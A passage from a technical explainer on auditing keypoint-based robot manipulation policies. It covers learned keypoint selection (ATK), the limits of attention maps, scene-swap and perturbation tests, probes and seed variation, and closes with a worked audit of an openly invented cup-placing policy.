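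The training conditions probably contributed to this dependence. In the simulator, the researchers added a constant random error of up to 0.05 radians to each joint reading, so the policy could not control the instrument precisely from those readings alone. With accurate joint readings, a policy might rely much less on the same five points.

### Learning which keypoints to keep

*ATK* (Zhang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) removes points as part of training. It starts with a large set of random points on one reference image, and pretrained networks find and track the same points in all the demonstrations. It then learns a mask that selects the points the policy needs.

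Each candidate point has a learned probability of being kept. At every training step, the method draws a value $m_i$ of 1 (keep) or 0 (drop) for each point and sets the dropped coordinates to zero. The policy π has to predict the expert's action a from the remaining coordinates. With k as the list of all the coordinates, training minimises

$$L = -\log \pi(a \mid m \odot k) + \alpha \sum_i m_i$$

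The first term is small when the policy gives the expert's action a high probability. The second adds a penalty α, 0.002 by default, for each point kept. The method uses a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax to calculate gradients through the all-or-nothing choice of keeping or dropping a point. It trains the mask and the policy together. In a new scene, the system finds the selected points by matching image features, tracks them and gives only these points to the policy.

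The formula favours keeping a point only if it lowers the average prediction loss by more than α. It therefore tends to remove points on irrelevant things and points on relevant objects that the tracker often loses.

Zhang, Mittal and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In the first, policies trained in simulation controlled a real arm fitted with chopsticks. The arm had to pick up sushi, lift a glass pot by its tip, and operate the button and the hand of a clock. Success averaged 64% across these tasks and all test conditions, compared with 4% for policies using colour or depth images and 2% for policies using 3D point clouds. The mask selected different points on the same clock for the button task and the hand task.

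In the second setting, a robot learned four tasks in a toy kitchen from 30 to 80 human demonstrations per task. The table gives the percentage of 20 attempts that succeeded. In each cell, the first figure is for new object positions only, and the second is for new positions with a changed background, distractors and coloured light.

| Task | ATK | Points chosen by GPT-4 | Random points | All candidate points | Colour images |
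|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a blanket | 85 / 60 | 60 / 25 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
| Folding a towel | 100 / 70 | 100 / 35 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 60 / 0 |
| Putting a grape in an oven | 80 / 65 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 45 / 0 |
| Filling a pan | 60 / 25 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 25 / 0 |

The policies in the column for all candidate points received every point that ATK had to choose from, and they almost always failed. The extra points evidently do harm, probably because the policy responds to their tracking errors or to chance correlations in the demonstrations. So a policy with many points on the right object may still be reacting to points elsewhere.

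Selection is better evidence of use than a picture, because the final policy receives no other points and each selected point was kept despite a penalty for keeping it. But it shows only that the selected points together are enough to predict the expert's actions in the demonstrations, not that they are the only useful ones. When GPT-4 chose the same number of points for the simulated clock button, success was 91%, compared with 97% for ATK. If two points carry the same information, the penalty favors dropping one of them, so an unselected point may be just as relevant as a selected one.

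The mask can also keep a point for the wrong reason. A point on a shadow that moves with the object predicts the expert's actions well until someone moves the lamp. The mask may also drop a point that matters only briefly. If a point lowers the loss by 0.1 in 1% of the frames, its average benefit is 0.001, which is less than the default penalty for keeping a point, so the mask may drop it even if those frames include the grasp.

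Zhang, Mittal and colleagues do not move the selected points in a trained policy to see how the action changes. They also describe the method as sensitive to its settings, so another run might select different points. Someone inspecting a learned keypoint bottleneck could add such a mask to it, but they would have to train a new policy with the mask, and the selection would apply to that policy instead of the original.

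### Comparing attention maps with behaviour

Researchers have examined the same problem in saliency and attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to influence a network. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used counterfactual tests to check claims based on saliency maps of Atari-playing agents. They concluded that the maps are best used as a source of hypotheses, not as explanations.

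Recent robotics papers include similar caveats. *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) describes its own attention maps as "a qualitative diagnostic rather than a causal attribution". *STAR* (2026) reports a test that altered a policy's internal values while it was running. The attention maps looked much the same afterwards, and the share of attention on the task's object hardly changed, so two different computations can produce nearly identical maps.

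Attention maps can still help in comparing policies. Across a range of pretrained image networks, Tsagkas and colleagues found that the success rate in visually changed scenes had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of attention on the robot and the relevant objects, and −0.87 with how widely the attention was spread. However, a better image network could cause both focused attention and robust behaviour, and correlations across models do not show which regions a particular policy uses.

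*ActGaze* (2026) puts the intervention first. It measures which image regions change the action when altered, then trains the policy to focus on them.

### Changing the scene

In a swap test, the inspector changes the background or adds a distractor but leaves the object in place. The keypoint network itself computes the new coordinates, so the test covers the whole system under realistic conditions. In one such test by Tsagkas and colleagues, a robot had to put a small box into a tin. When up to seven everyday items were added to the scene, its success rate fell from 87.5% to 17.5% with ordinary image features and from 85% to 75% with attentive pooling.

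When a robot fails with a distractor present, the distractor may have pulled keypoints off the object, or the policy may have reacted to keypoints on the background. To help distinguish these causes, the inspector should record the keypoints with and without the distractor. The inspector can also leave the distractor in place but give the policy the coordinates recorded without it. If the robot then succeeds, the changed coordinates caused the failure. The inspector can restore only some of them to narrow down which ones were responsible.

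In *AFFORD2ACT*, the success rate fell from 92% to 84% with new backgrounds or lighting and to 78% with distractors. Singh and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the networks that place and track the points, so a policy can use its keypoints properly and still fail because those keypoints are in the wrong place.

Success rates can also miss small effects. Zhuang and colleagues ran their real robot on the same 50 targets with and without a second robot in view, and compared where the hand stopped. With robot-centric pooling, most differences were within 1 cm. Paired comparisons like this can reveal a consistent displacement even if the robot still grasps the object. They are especially useful in small tests, because ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

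The recolouring test from the previous section measures how far the keypoints move, but it can also show whether the policy's action changes. If the action changes but the coordinates do not, the colour information must have reached the policy another way, such as through heatmap strengths or a second camera.

### Probes and other seeds

A probe for colour or identity can show that the coordinates contain information about appearance, but not that the policy uses it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues raise this objection to probes of robot policies in general. As with heatmaps, a probe that finds nothing may be too weak. Suppose a keypoint is always in the correct position when the cup is blue, but 2 pixels to the left or right, with equal probability, when the cup is red. The average position is the same for both colours, so a linear probe finds nothing, but a probe that can square the displacement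 easily identifies the colour.

Retraining the policy with other random seeds helps show whether it relies on an irrelevant cue because of the data or by chance. If every run relies on the same cue, the demonstrations are probably responsible, but if only some do, the inspector has to test each policy before using it. Runs can differ widely. In the FocusPool experiments, policies trained without early guidance on where to focus averaged 40.7% success on one pick-and-place task over three seeds, while the best run reached 60%.

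### A worked audit of an invented policy

The following policy and its numbers are invented. A robot picks up a red cup and puts it on a tray. The policy receives the robot's joint angles and 16 keypoints from a fixed camera, and it outputs the next target position for the hand. In 50 ordinary trials, the robot grasps the cup 47 times and places it correctly each time.

The dots in the picture look ideally placed, with 1 to 6 on the cup, 7 to 10 on the gripper, 11 to 13 on the tray and 14 to 16 on the table. The inspector starts with 200 recorded frames from just before the grasp and shifts groups of dots by 8 pixels, or 2 cm on the table. For the tray, they use frames in which the robot is carrying the cup.

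| Test | Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Shift dots 1–6 together | Hand target moves 1.5 cm | The policy uses the cup's dots, with a gain of 0.75 |
| Shift dots 4–6 together | No change | It does not use these three in this phase |
| Shift dots 1, 2 and 3 one at a time | 0.3, 1.1 and 0.9 cm | The sum is 2.3 cm, not 1.5, so the effects do not simply add up and cannot rank the dots |
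| Shift dots 7–10 together | No change | It does not use the gripper's dots here, and may rely on the joint angles |
| Shift dot 14 | 0.4 cm | It uses a dot on the table, which turns out to lie on the cup's shadow |
| Shift dots 11–13 while carrying | 0.1 cm | It almost ignores the tray |
| Move the real cup by 2 cm | Hand target moves 1.9 cm | The cup's dots and the shadow together account for the movement |
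| Move the real tray by 6 cm | Cup lands 0.3 cm from the old spot; 0 of 10 placed correctly | The robot goes to a nearly fixed place |

The two tests with real objects agree with the tests on recorded frames, so the group shifts were probably realistic enough. The inspector then changes the scene and counts the grasps in 50 attempts.

- With a new tablecloth, dots 15 and 16 jump, but the robot still grasps the cup 46 times. The policy does not noticeably depend on these two dots.
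- Moving the lamp shifts dot 14 by 16 pixels, or 4 cm. The hand misses its usual target by 0.8 cm, as the earlier gain of 0.2 predicts, and grasps fall to 33. The shadow is a shortcut.
- With an identical second cup in view, grasps fall to 5. Dots 1 to 3 now lie between the cups, and dot 14 lies between their shadows. When the inspector restores the coordinates of these four dots, grasps return to 46, so their displacement caused the failures.

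Next, the inspector recolours the cup pale yellow in the recorded images. Dots 1 to 3 move by 6 pixels, or 1.5 cm, and the hand target moves by 1.1 cm, which matches the gain of 0.75. With a real yellow cup, the robot succeeds in 21 of 50 grasps. A probe trained on the coordinates of the cup's dots distinguishes red from yellow in 90% of new images. Every image appears in both colours, so the cup's true position cannot explain this result, and the coordinates must contain colour information. The recolouring test shows that the resulting shift in the dots affects the robot's action.

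Finally, the inspector trains four more policies with different seeds. All five ignore the tray, which suggests that it never moved in the demonstrations. Only two of the five use the shadow, so whether a policy learns that shortcut depends partly on chance.

The tests show that the hand follows a single red cup under the usual lamp, mostly through three of its six dots and partly through its shadow. The policy does not locate the tray, although three dots follow it accurately. New demonstrations should vary the tray's position, the lighting and the cup's colour, and the inspector should then repeat the tests on the retrained policy.
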